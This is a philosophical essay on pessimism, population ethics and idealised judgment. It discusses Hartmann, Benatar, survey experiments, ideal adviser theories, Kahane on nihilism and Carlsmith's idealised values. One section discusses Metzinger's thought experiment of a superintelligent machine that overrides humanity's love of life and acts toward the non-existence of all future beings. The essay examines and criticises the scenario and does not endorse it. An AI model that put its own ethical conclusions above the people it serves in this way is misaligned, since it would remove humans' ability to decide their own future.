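A natural reply to Benatar is that nobody else is entitled to tell people who are glad to be alive that their lives are bad. The strength of this reply depends on what, if anything, is wrong with their reports. People who forget last month's migraines are mistaken about how their lives have gone, but someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair and now enjoys her days may not be mistaken about anything. If welfare consists of good experiences, adapting has improved her life. If it consists of satisfied desires, adapting may also have improved it by changing what she wants. She could be content and still be badly wrong about her life as it is now only if welfare consists of a list of goods that benefit people whatever they feel.

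Even sincere reports may not answer the question researchers have in mind. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, co-written by the economist Miles Kimball, found that people answering questions about happiness think about different things from those researchers assume. The ladder question, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World*, also refers to the best possible life "for you", and people with narrow hopes may picture a rather modest life at the top of the ladder.

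Participants in the experiments were willing to overrule other people's verdicts on their own lives. In the experiment with equally intense feelings, they read that the inhabitants would consider anything above an even balance better than nothing. Those who judged whole lives still required, on average, that the inhabitants be happy 60% of the time for their lives to be worth living. If a woman who is happy 55% of the time called her life worth living, the average participant would disagree. Someone can consistently judge lives this way, but only by denying that a person's own verdict settles the matter.

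### What a prompt to think harder can show

Caviola and colleagues tested whether reflection changes people's answers by telling some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think "long and hard" and not to trust their first response blindly. In one experiment, 213 people compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with 100,000 people at some lower level. When that level was 70, those following their gut leaned slightly towards the smaller population, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while those told to reflect leaned slightly towards the larger one, averaging 4.2. In general, reflection led people to judge populations less by average happiness and more by total happiness, which favours a large and happy future.

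Telling participants to reflect did not change their answers much. In the last experiment, one option was a world of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, at −100. The other contained the same people plus 1,000 more at −90, which gives it a better average but almost twice as much total suffering. Participants tended to prefer the second world, even when told to reflect. Yet when asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for such people to come into existence, they answered, on average, that it is bad. Reflective equilibrium would require these participants to change one of the two answers, and a sentence or two of instructions did not lead them to do so.

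Many participants were confused about the question in ways that an ideal reasoner would not be. A quarter of the people recruited for the first of these two experiments failed a check on what level 0 meant, and most of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded them, though including them didn't change the pattern of results. In another experiment, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 at level 40 have the same total happiness.

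Coleman and colleagues trained some of their 568 participants for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned the method, but they gave preventing extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did. However, the training was about risk and didn't have them reconsider whether humanity's future is valuable.

Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought might lead more people to that view, but they don't treat the answers they collected as well-considered. People who are good at such puzzles may also differ from others in their values or education, so the correlation doesn't show how reflection would affect everybody else's views.

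If moral reflection is a long, partly random walk, as Forethought describes it, these prompts cover only its beginning. Philosophers have taken it much further, and after decades of argument Benatar, Broome and Frick still disagree about whether happy lives add value. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public. The existential-risk group had probably thought about extinction for much longer than the other participants, but many may have joined the cause because they already held that view.

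## Hartmann's rational humanity and Metzinger's benevolent machine

Telling people to think harder barely changes their answers about whether life and humanity are worth it. A much wiser mind might still answer differently. Two German philosophers, writing about 150 years apart, each imagined a wiser mind that concludes non-existence is better. Eduard von Hartmann imagined humanity itself in its old age, and Thomas Metzinger imagined a benevolent machine. Both philosophers think most people disagree because instinct makes us love life whether or not it is good.

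### Hartmann's balance of pleasure and pain

Hartmann (1869), in *Philosophy of the Unconscious*, asks whether the world's existence is preferable to its non-existence. He begins with gloomy remarks by Plato, Kant, Fichte and Schelling, but sets them aside because brilliant people tend to be melancholy and the world should not be judged by their standard. He turns to an imaginary man in his prime who is well educated and fortunate. Death tells the man that his time is up but offers him exactly the same life again, with no memory of having lived it before. Hartmann doubts that the man would accept, provided he is calm and his answer doesn't come from the instinct to live at any cost. This proviso makes the test rather one-sided, because Hartmann can attribute a yes to that instinct.

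Hartmann admits that a louse would happily repeat its life, and that people should not judge that life by how they would feel in its place. He holds that every being is exactly as happy as it feels, and that a pleasure that rests on an illusion is still a real pleasure. But a louse can be wrong about the total of its pleasures and pains, and so can people, because they forget unpleasant experiences, expect a better future than they will get, and pretend to be happier than they are. Benatar lists similar psychological tendencies. Hartmann adds that many pleasures will disappear once people see through the illusions behind them, and his prediction about the future depends on this.

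He gives five general reasons why pain outweighs pleasure:

- Both tire the nerves. Tiredness makes us even keener for a pain to stop, but it dulls a pleasure.
- Most pleasure is relief from pain, and relief doesn't make up for the pain. Nobody would agree to be stretched on the rack to enjoy the release.
- Pain forces itself on our attention, while we often notice a satisfaction only by contrast with something worse.
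- Satisfaction soon fades, but an unsatisfied desire goes on hurting.
- Equal amounts of pleasure and pain don't cancel out. Hartmann would rather hear nothing than five minutes of discord followed by five minutes of fine music.

He compares the world to a lottery in which players pay the full price for their tickets but receive their winnings with a deduction.

Hartmann then goes through the good things in life one by one. He argues that health, youth, freedom and financial security only bring people up to the zero level, and that love, ambition and hope cause more pain than pleasure. Art and science bring more pleasure than pain, but few people can really enjoy them, and those few feel life's other sorrows more keenly.

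This makes him a less extreme pessimist than Arthur Schopenhauer, who argued that pleasure is merely the absence of pain and that no amount of it can make up for any pain. Hartmann rejects both claims and calls the second "eccentric". By his standard, a world with enough pleasure would be worth having. He rejects the good future only because he thinks it is impossible, since any world in which creatures have desires will contain more pain than pleasure.

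### Three illusions

Hartmann thought humanity had held three illusions about happiness, one after another. In the ancient world, people believed, as children do, that individuals could be happy in this life. When that hope failed, Christianity taught them to expect happiness after death. Modern people expect progress to bring happiness to the world in the future. Hartmann thought his contemporaries were only at the beginning of this third illusion, and he didn't expect to persuade many of them to give it up.

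Common-sense utopia would fulfil the hope that Hartmann calls the third illusion, so his reasons for thinking that progress will disappoint us matter most here. He allows that people might conquer infectious diseases, make food from inorganic matter in laboratories and keep the population in line with the food supply. But he says all of this only removes evils, and at best would bring people close to the zero level. He adds that people quickly get used to improvements, and asks who feels better off than thirty years ago because there are now railways.

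He expects an advanced society to be *more* aware of its emptiness than a poor one, for several reasons:

- While life is hard, people blame their discontent on poverty, disease or bad government. As these disappear, they have nothing left to blame and begin to see that the discontent comes from wanting things at all.
- Education makes people more sensitive to their troubles. The workers of his day lived in "truly golden" conditions compared with two hundred years earlier, he claims, yet felt their poverty more.
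- Education also destroys illusions without removing the impulses behind them. Someone who has seen through ambition still feels it, like a miser who knows that his treasure chest is empty but can't stop treating it as full.
- Even art and science will give less pleasure. Research will become the work of large teams of respectable mediocrities, and art will be what a Berlin farce is to a stockbroker after a day at the exchange.

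In the end, humanity will resemble an old man without heirs. It will have given up on happiness and will want only an end to pain.

Hartmann is probably right that people get used to railways, but this doesn't show that they get used to everything. He also claims that poorer and less educated nations are happier, but in Gallup's surveys Finns rate their lives far higher than Afghans do. He can't easily say that the Finns are deceiving themselves, because on his theory they should have fewer illusions than Afghans. He could say that no country has yet progressed far enough for disillusionment to set in, but then his prediction would have little support from present evidence.

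Some of Hartmann's other evidence suggests a less drastic conclusion. If people are bored once they are safe and well fed, they may need better things to do. He considers art and science the best candidates and rules them out by predicting that both will decline. He admits that he can support the prediction about art only by comparing humanity's development with the stages of a human life.

### The decision to stop willing

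Hartmann doesn't expect this disillusioned humanity simply to stop having children. His prediction depends on his metaphysics, in which a single unconscious mind underlies everything. Its blind will makes the world exist, and its reason gives the world order. The will strives for happiness but gets misery, and it never learns from this. Reason can't stop the will directly, so it produces conscious beings who can eventually understand the problem and turn against the will. Hartmann can therefore call this the best of all possible worlds, because it can end itself, and still think it worse than no world.

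He opposes individual suicide as selfish and useless, because the will would go on producing other people. The same goes for the death of everyone at once. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive describes his theory as a treatment of "universal suicide", but Hartmann says explicitly that mass suicide would not achieve the goal. He has in mind a collective act of will that would make the entire cosmos disappear. It would require three conditions:

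1. Most of the will active in the universe must be found in humanity.
2. The people who have most of that will must see the misery of existence and long for it to end.
3. Communication must be good enough for the peoples of the Earth to decide together at the same moment.

Willing would then stop because a desire not to will had grown strong enough to cancel the desire to live, much as a person's ambition fades when they come to despise the people whose praise they wanted. Hartmann offers all this only to suggest that such an ending is conceivable, and does not claim to describe how it will happen.

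Until then, he wants people to commit themselves fully to life by working, raising families and promoting progress, because he thinks progress brings the end nearer. For many generations, his followers would behave much like people who expect progress to make everyone happy.

Without Hartmann's metaphysics, a decision to stop willing would not remove the stars or the animals. It would amount to everyone freely choosing to have no children, as in Holtug's case of the last generation. Hartmann's objection to mass suicide would also apply to it, because new conscious beings might evolve and "the whole misery would begin over again".

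### Replies from the dispute over pessimism

In a review of Beiser's *Weltschmerz* (2016), Valverde finds it curious that German intellectuals became so gloomy after 1850, while the economy was booming. Beiser describes the long controversy that followed. According to Hassan, in *Nietzsche's Struggle against Pessimism*, the defenders of pessimism included Agnes Taubert (Hartmann's first wife) and Olga Plümacher, and its opponents included the positivist Eugen Dühring and several followers of Kant.

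Plümacher, who had no formal training in philosophy, stated the position more clearly than Hartmann did. According to Janaway's *Worse than the best possible pessimism*, Plümacher reduced it to two claims: there is more displeasure than pleasure in the world, and it would therefore be better if the world did not exist.

Janaway objects that the argument for the first claim is circular. Hartmann and Plümacher say that most pleasures are mere relief because the world contains more pain than pleasure, which is what they are trying to prove. Their point about tiredness is also weaker than it looks, because time can dull suffering as well as pleasure. People partly adapt to terrible injuries, as they do to winning the lottery. Hartmann mentions that great pain can blunt the nerves, but treats this as an exception.

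The second claim follows from the first only if pleasure and pain are all that matter. As Janaway points out, this is hard to reconcile with the other half of Hartmann's philosophy, according to which the world is getting better ethically and aesthetically. If those improvements have value of their own, they might make existence worthwhile despite the pain. If they matter only because of the pleasure they bring, and pain will always be greater, it is hard to see why anyone should call the view optimistic. Hartmann maintains that, however long we think about it, happiness is the only thing to which we can assign absolute value, but anyone who values knowledge or friendship for its own sake will deny this.

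Critics also accused pessimists of quietism, the attitude that nothing is worth doing. Hartmann's programme of working towards the end of the world was meant to answer them. According to Shapshay's review of *Weltschmerz*, Hartmann held that trying to make the masses happier is hopeless, but that an elite can justify its existence by contributing to culture, whose development depends on social inequality. Shapshay finds this view morally repugnant.

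Nietzsche ridiculed the scheme and called Hartmann an "unconscious parodist". Beiser considers the ending "fantastic" and hard to reconcile with Hartmann's belief that life is still worth living. Janaway defends Hartmann against the charge of inconsistency, because Hartmann thinks life is worth living as a way of bringing the end closer. The scheme may therefore be consistent, but Janaway still finds it implausible.

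### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) tells a similar story without the cosmic will. Evolution explains our love of life, and a superintelligence sees through it. The story has four main premises:

- **The machine shares our values and reasons better than we do.** It has access to all human science and respects our interests. People have come to accept it as an authority on ethics as well as on facts.
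- **Lives contain more suffering than their owners notice.** The machine finds that the bad outweighs the good in the life of nearly every creature that evolution has produced.
- **Suffering isn't simply the opposite of joy.** It comes with an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, even of the self falling apart. Most people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. The machine concludes that, without realising it, we value minimising suffering more than increasing happiness.
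- **Human beings have an existence bias.** They will do almost anything to go on existing, even when it is against their interests, and so they can't accept what the machine has found.

The machine also knows that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence". It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't describe what it does next, though he imagines it gently explaining its results. He notes that antinatalists generally don't support killing anyone. He thinks people would immediately declare war on the machine.

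Metzinger insists that this is "not a prediction", and he gives it no probability. The scenario is a thought experiment meant to show that a purely ethical mind could reach such a conclusion without contradiction. It does this fairly well, but one can just as consistently describe a benevolent superintelligence that studies the same creatures and finds their lives better than they think. The scenario undermines the assumption that a wiser and kinder mind must agree with us. It gives no reason to expect disagreement unless its premises are true.

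The machine hasn't discovered any moral facts either. Metzinger denies that there are any, and says that sentences about what people ought to do are neither true nor false. The machine takes the intuitions people already have, such as that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and looks for the best way to make them consistent. This is close to reflective equilibrium, except that the machine does it for us.

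Metzinger also considers that the premise about hidden suffering may be false, or that people could make it false. In his "Scenario 2", meditation, new drugs or brain technology make human lives worth living, perhaps with the machine's help. The machine might redesign our brains so that our lives have a positive balance, or free us from the contrast between pleasure and pain altogether. He adds that even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", wild animals would still suffer around them.

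Common-sense utopia resembles Scenario 2, except that its animals suffer very little. The machine judges "given its current environment", so it might well approve of such a future. It would disapprove only if it gave avoiding suffering absolute priority over happiness, or thought happiness had no value. Metzinger raises both possibilities and leaves them open.

### Whether its origin discredits the love of life

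A debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Hartmann finds one in the novelist Jean Paul, who wrote that we love life "because we must love it" and wrongly infer from this love that life must be beautiful. In Metzinger's modern version, a living body constantly struggles to stay in one piece, so evolution had to motivate it somehow. He cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that organisms predict their own continued existence and act to make the prediction come true. Metzinger thinks this may help explain what the Buddha called the craving for existence.

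Animals that clung to life would leave more offspring than animals that didn't, whether or not their lives were good. Our attachment to life is therefore weak evidence that life is good, but it isn't evidence that life is bad. If a thermometer is stuck at twenty degrees, you can't tell from it whether the room is warm or cold. To argue that life is bad, Hartmann still needs his balance of pleasures and pains, and Metzinger needs his premise about hidden suffering.

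Existence bias, as Metzinger defines it, is also a bias in favour of prolonging one's *own* existence, but the judgement that a world of happy people is better than an empty one is about other people, most of whom don't exist yet. Someone terrified of dying can still believe, as defenders of the procreation asymmetry do, that creating happy people doesn't make the world better. A wish to survive or a desire for descendants may influence opinions about the future of strangers, but this needs a separate argument.

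The denial of moral facts creates a further difficulty. Debunking arguments are easiest to understand when there is a truth to be wrong about, as when a belief would have helped our ancestors even if it was false. If there is no truth about whether existence is good, the love of life can't be wrong about it. It can still conflict with other things people want, but then the machine needs a reason to treat the wish to avoid suffering as a value and the wish to exist as a bias, when evolution produced both.

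Metzinger could answer that people would disown the wish to exist if they fully understood it, as many smokers disown their craving for cigarettes. Perhaps some would, but others might understand exactly where the wish came from and still want to live, just as parents don't stop loving their children when they learn why evolution favours parental love.

### Evolved pain and gloomy philosophers

The reply to Benatar's distrust of evolved optimism also applies to Metzinger's machine. Our horror of pain evolved too, so the machine would have to distrust the intuition that suffering matters more than joy. The urgency of suffering also isn't a reliable guide to its importance. An itch is much harder to ignore than an old friendship, but few people would give up the friendship to avoid the itch.

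A pessimist can reply that nobody needs a theory to know that pain is bad. Someone who has just burned a hand isn't relying on a belief that evolution might have distorted. This seems right, but it is also true of joy, since a woman laughing with her friends doesn't have to infer that the evening is good. Hartmann himself says that feelings can't be mistaken and that people make mistakes when they add them up. Evolution could have distorted the addition in either direction.

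Low mood is another possible source of error. Hartmann relies on this when he refuses to take the word of melancholy geniuses. He also remarks that some people always see the future as black and others as rosy, and that no trait of character depends more on the state of the body. Yet he warns his readers only against hope because, he argues, hope would be useful even if life were worthless, whereas a gloomy disposition would serve no purpose if life were good. But a condition can be common without serving a purpose, as short sight is. A low mood makes unhappy memories easier to recall, so it can distort the sum as much as hope does.

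Plümacher saw the danger in other pessimists. She distinguished philosophical pessimism from *Weltschmerz*, a self-absorbed sorrow about the world that she called a "sickness of youth", and noticed that people who suffer from it take a certain pleasure in being miserable. Janaway thinks she was right to find traces of it in Schopenhauer, especially in his writing on the sufferings of genius. Plümacher believed that a philosopher can escape it by treating his own feelings as a few among all the feelings in the world.

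That is a sensible aim, but someone still has to estimate how much those feelings add up to, and mood can influence the estimate. Mood matters less for arguments such as Benatar's asymmetry, whose steps readers can check together whatever their mood. Hartmann's case is more vulnerable because so much of it consists of estimates, such as how much pain love causes, though a cheerful critic's estimates are vulnerable in the same way.

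Metzinger's machine presumably has no low moods, and he says it wouldn't hesitate to end its own existence if it saw good reason to. It may therefore be free of both biases, but it still has to decide how much joy makes up for an hour of grief. Removing every bias doesn't supply an answer, and neither does more data about brains. The machine has to get one from people's attitudes or from its builders' instructions.

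### What the makers meant by "ethics"

Gloor develops this objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. Gloor argues that there is probably no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so "find out what is ethical" is not yet a definite instruction. The makers must first decide what they mean by "ethics" or "altruism", because people use these words loosely and may mean different things by them. Making the machine more intelligent won't fix an instruction that is vague or badly thought out.

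The makers might try to avoid the problem by letting the machine learn from examples, but they would still have to choose and label the examples and decide what the machine should look for in them. If it looks for *revealed preferences*, the ones people show in their choices, it can never find an existence bias, because people choose to go on living and it will record that they prefer to live. If it looks for what people would want if they were better informed and more principled, it may find such a bias. But people's wishes conflict, and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. The machine might recommend antinatalism if it gives priority to relief from suffering, or the opposite if it gives priority to the plans and relationships people care about.

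Gloor says the idea of existence bias has "substantial merit", and there may also be many reasons to give suffering more weight than happiness. But Gloor objects that Metzinger's story leaves out people's life goals and where they find meaning. Someone may know that finishing a novel will make her miserable for years and still want to finish it. A machine that weighed only her feelings would not take that goal into account.

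The machine could reach a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects only if its makers had allowed for such a result. Gloor considers what people should think if it did. If the machine could persuade them by honest argument, they might accept that it had understood their values better than they had. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting how they had set it up and trusting their own conviction that the result was unacceptable. Those who trusted their conviction could say that the machine had worked out only one interpretation of human values, based on its makers' choices.

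Gloor points out that ruling out an antinatalist answer from the start would make the wish to go on existing an axiom that nobody could question, although people have often been wrong about morality. With too little guidance, however, the inquiry might reach a conclusion that has nothing to do with what anyone now means by ethics.

This reply is effective against anyone who takes the scenario as evidence that life is bad, but less so against Metzinger, who claims only that the scenario is conceivable. It applies equally to a machine that studies humanity and concludes that life is wonderful, because that conclusion would also depend on how the makers had defined the task.

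Gloor would rather look for a future that has the broadest possible support among people with very different values, contains comparatively little suffering, and includes safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support probably rules out universal antinatalism but not Scenario 2. Gloor cares a great deal about reducing suffering, yet thinks it would be uncooperative to object if some people's utopia included rock climbing, with its aching muscles and moments of fear. Common-sense utopia seems to meet the first two conditions. The third is about getting there, since an attempt to create a utopia might go wrong and leave things much worse than if nobody had tried.

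## An ideal adviser who finds our lives not worth living

Metzinger's machine works out one set of values for everybody. Many philosophers would instead idealise people one at a time, so that an improved version of each person judges her life. David Sobel argued that even this judge might conclude that someone living an ordinary life would be better off dead, though the approach seems safer because nobody has to answer to a stranger's values.

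### What the adviser is for

On the full information account, what is good for you is whatever you would prefer if you knew everything relevant. But knowing everything would change what you need. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, although your fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up. *Ideal adviser theories* solve this problem by defining what is good for you as what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you as you actually are.

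Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this kind of theory in 1874, in which a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every option. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want. Rosati (1995) gave these theories their name.

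Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to two intuitions. One is that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects with what moves or could move her. The other is that people's motives improve as they learn more.

The adviser needs an enormous amount of knowledge. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how each repair to the theory leads to another. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so her adviser must have no false beliefs. Dave is lonely but has never realized that a cat would help, so his adviser must have no gaps in his knowledge. Some people want to go to the opera only after hearing some, so the adviser needs experience as well as facts. An impatient man may be unable to appreciate parenthood until he becomes more patient, so the adviser must consider every option from every personality and outlook the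 person could come to have, which Noggle says makes the adviser almost godlike.

### Sobel's objection

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He thinks a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that remembering a life from such a different standpoint is a good guide to what it was like to live it. He also suspects the process might drive the adviser mad.

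Even if the adviser stays sane, she will have known lives far better than any human one. If an accident left you with severe mental damage, you might remember how you used to live and think you would be better off dead, even if your new life had plenty of good things in it. The adviser might see your undamaged life the same way. Her verdict would then reflect how far your life falls below the best ones she has known, rather than how good or bad it is for you.

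Sobel presents this as a reason to reject the theory, not to think we are better off dead. But anyone who accepts the theory has to take the verdict seriously, and it extends easily to a whole society. Each of the hundred billion inhabitants of common-sense utopia has an ideal adviser, who has perhaps lived for a million years with senses and friendships that no human brain could support. If every adviser would rather her counterpart died, life in common-sense utopia is bad for everyone living it, although nobody there suffers. Making the inhabitants happier might not help, as long as the advisers have known something better still. Moorhouse and MacAskill complain that a pleasant future falls far short of the best, but by the advisers' verdict it would be worse than nothing.

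The extension needs one more step, because an adviser who thinks someone would be better off dead is judging the rest of a life already under way. To reject a future that hasn't begun, the advisers would have to wish that their counterparts had never existed, which is a judgement about whether those lives should have started. An adviser appalled by human limitations would probably make both judgements for the same reason. But she would be judging only what is good for her counterpart, and a society could also have impersonal value.

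### Whether the contrast can justify the verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, blames the adviser's gloom on the way humans judge outcomes. According to prospect theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses typically hurt 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. These judgements can be inconsistent, and experimenters can exploit them to lead people into circular preferences. Yudkowsky thinks a properly idealised adviser would have to replace them with consistent judgements about the outcomes themselves. She would also have an accurate model of the actual person, so she would know that modest improvements could bring that person great joy.

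A numerical example supports him. Suppose your life has a welfare of 80, death counts as 0, and the adviser is used to 1,000 and counts losses double. Your life is 920 below her reference point, so it scores −1,840. Death is 1,000 below it and scores −2,000, so she should still prefer that you live. She reaches Sobel's verdict only if she measures your life from 1,000 but treats death as neutral, and nothing justifies using two reference points.

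People sometimes say they would rather die than lose what they have, but part of what they dread is the pain of remembering what they lost. You have never lived the adviser's life, so you don't have this pain. Yudkowsky's reply works even if your life can't get better.

It does leave open where a consistent adviser would rank your life. She may have come to care only about things that no human can do or feel, and so might value your life no more than your death, without comparing it to her own. Removing her loss aversion wouldn't reverse this, because the cause would be a change in her values.

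A natural reply is that the adviser should judge your life by how you respond to it. Railton's version seems to require something like this, since the adviser must want things for you *as you are*. A woman who loves her garden isn't disappointed to lack pleasures only a galaxy-sized mind could feel. This reply also works when improvement is impossible, and an adviser who judged this way would presumably approve of common-sense utopia.

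Ideal adviser theories exist because people's own responses can mislead them. Yudkowsky mentions that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. The adviser should therefore predict your responses without automatically endorsing them, and she needs some way to decide which ones count. She could discount contentment that rests on a false belief, as when someone wrongly thinks his friends are loyal. But the friendships in common-sense utopia are real, so she can't discount its inhabitants' contentment for that reason.

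Sobel could answer that an adviser like this may still fail to understand what she is predicting. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he writes that the limitations the theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, it means a lot when a busy friend gives up a free afternoon to help you move house. Someone with unlimited time and energy might know that this matters to you but be unable to see why it should.

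Other critics of Sobel say that the obvious advice to someone with a limited life is to improve it, not to end it. They argue that if a person can be turned into an ideal adviser, it should be possible to raise the actual person to the same level. But the theory depends only on what the adviser would want if she existed, so nobody has to know how to create her. If she ranks an improved life first, death second and the person's present life third, she will recommend death once improvement is impossible. The same reasoning applies to common-sense utopia if its inhabitants have already reached the limit of what creatures like them can enjoy.

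In *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, the blogger Gwern dismisses the adviser's madness and contempt as obvious anthropomorphism, since a powerful enough mind wouldn't have to react as a human would. That may well be true, but the theory needs the adviser to be a version of you. The less she resembles a human, the harder it is to explain why her wishes should determine what is good for you.

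### Why listen to the adviser?

Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that she may not care what her adviser wants. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand fully how this feels to them, but the woman herself lacks empathy, so she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would want her to.

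Rosati also doubts that the idea of a single adviser is coherent. Trying both liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes much, but a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness each require a different sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would change so readily that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question.

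Loeb's two intuitions help explain the problem. Giving the adviser more information and experience should improve her motives, but it also makes her less like the person she advises, so her wishes have less to do with what motivates that person. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks someone can reasonably say "So what?" to an ideal observer's opinion.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to restore the connection by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser would speak for something she already cares about. This works for people who admire what their advisers have become. But few people have an ideal that would lead them to accept advice to die from an adviser who merely finds human life too small.

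A more modest theory could give the adviser only as much information as the person can absorb. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept this. This restriction would weaken Sobel's objection, because an adviser with human limits could never have lived a superhuman life. She might still have known unusually good human lives, but those would differ little, if at all, from the lives in common-sense utopia.

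### The adviser who wants nothing

Full information might also go wrong by extinguishing the adviser's desires. Hartmann predicted something similar, that humanity would see through its illusions one by one until it wanted only an end to pain. An adviser might go further and want nothing at all, for herself or for you.

Such an adviser would not think you better off dead, because that would be a preference. If her wishes determine what is good for you, neither living nor dying is good or bad for you. If every member of a society had an adviser like this, the society would be worthless in the weak sense, neither better nor worse for them than its absence.

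Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* helps clarify whether an ideal adviser's judgment that our lives are not worth living would show that nothing matters. He defines nihilism as the view that nothing is good or bad and that nobody has any reason to do, want or feel anything. He distinguishes the truth of nihilism from belief in it. If nihilism were true, nothing bad would follow, since it couldn't be bad that nothing matters. There would be no reason either to go on living or not to.

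*Believing* in nihilism could have drastic effects, however, whether or not it is true. Someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will stop believing that suffering, justice or anything else matters. Our concerns tend to follow our beliefs about value. A birdwatcher who decides that birdwatching is pointless will probably stop caring about it. Kahane argues that someone who really accepted nihilism would lose many or most of their concerns in the same way, including moral ideals, long-term goals and personal projects.

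He expects some animal drives to survive, such as aversion to pain and attraction to sensory pleasure. An adviser left with only these drives would not be completely indifferent. She might still prefer common-sense utopia to an empty world, because people in the utopia have a great deal of pleasure and very little pain.

Kahane also describes people who cared about almost nothing because of brain damage. One former university professor would sit motionless for long periods, able to answer questions but, he said, thinking of nothing. Another patient said after recovering that she hadn't spoken because her mind was empty and "Nothing mattered." No argument had led them to this indifference. Someone can therefore stop caring without discovering that nothing is worth caring about, and an adviser who had absorbed a billion lives might have broken down in a similar way.

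For a realist, an adviser's indifference is no evidence about value if it came from a breakdown, and if it came from believing in nihilism, it carries only as much weight as the argument for nihilism. A subjectivist has more trouble dismissing the indifference, since on an ideal adviser theory nothing is good for you unless your adviser wants it for you. The subjectivist could exclude advisers who have stopped caring, but would need a reason besides disliking the result.

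She could also go back to what people care about. Kahane retells a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare about a young Swiss guest who read Camus, concluded that nothing mattered, and fell into despair. Hare told him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and asked whose concern was in question. The guest admitted he was concerned about many things, and Hare reports that the crisis passed. If Hare is right about what "matters" means, things matter to the inhabitants of common-sense utopia whatever their advisers feel. Kahane thinks Hare may have been wrong, because people may mean that things matter objectively, in which case the guest's concerns would not have answered his worry.

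We have little evidence that full information would extinguish desire. Many philosophers think that people would go on much as before even if they were convinced that nothing mattered. Kahane points out that most people who call morality an error still believe that other things matter, and that people can defend a radical philosophical claim without really believing it. He admits that what would happen to people who really believed that nothing mattered is partly an empirical question.

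Philosophers also disagree about what nihilists should feel. In *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, Hazlett argues that nihilism seems to demand total indifference because desiring something is a way of evaluating it and can be irrational. Kahane sees no logical conflict between believing in nihilism and continuing to care, and he thinks despair would be confused. Elson, in *No Point of View Except Ours?*, finds despair understandable because nihilism would disappoint our hope that some things matter independently of us.

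Kahane makes a practical argument like Pascal's wager. If nihilism is true and nothing matters, it makes no difference whether we believe it. But if some things do matter, believing it would be extremely harmful, because we would stop caring about them. So we have a reason not to believe in nihilism, and even not to investigate whether it is true. The argument suggests that people in a good future might have a reason to leave some of their ideal reflection unfinished, though it is not evidence against nihilism.

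### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

Even an adviser who still has strong desires may want things you can't understand. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something no human has a concept for. He says it is a bit like happiness, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe solemnly tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

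Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe's judgement if he went through the same changes, but his agreement wouldn't show whether the changes had revealed his values or replaced them. With a robot programmed to maximise paperclips, one could enlarge its mind and check that the instruction stayed the same, or just read the instruction without idealising the robot. Human values, by contrast, are a mix of desires, habits and principles that often conflict. We need idealisation to sort them out, so we have no finished set of values against which to check the result.

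Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists without falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing, while one who has will say it opened his eyes. What the ideal version of him wants could depend on whether that version has read the novel.

There are several ways to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each:

- Give the person full information. But learning things in a different order may lead to different values, and if the facts you have now can't tell you what to want, more facts may not either.
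- Use the procedure that the person already favours. But people have mixed feelings about how to reflect, and they would want to be able to discover that their favourite method was a mistake.
- Use the procedure that the person's ideal self would favour. But this is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. A man whom someone had brainwashed into loving paperclips might also approve of the brainwashing.

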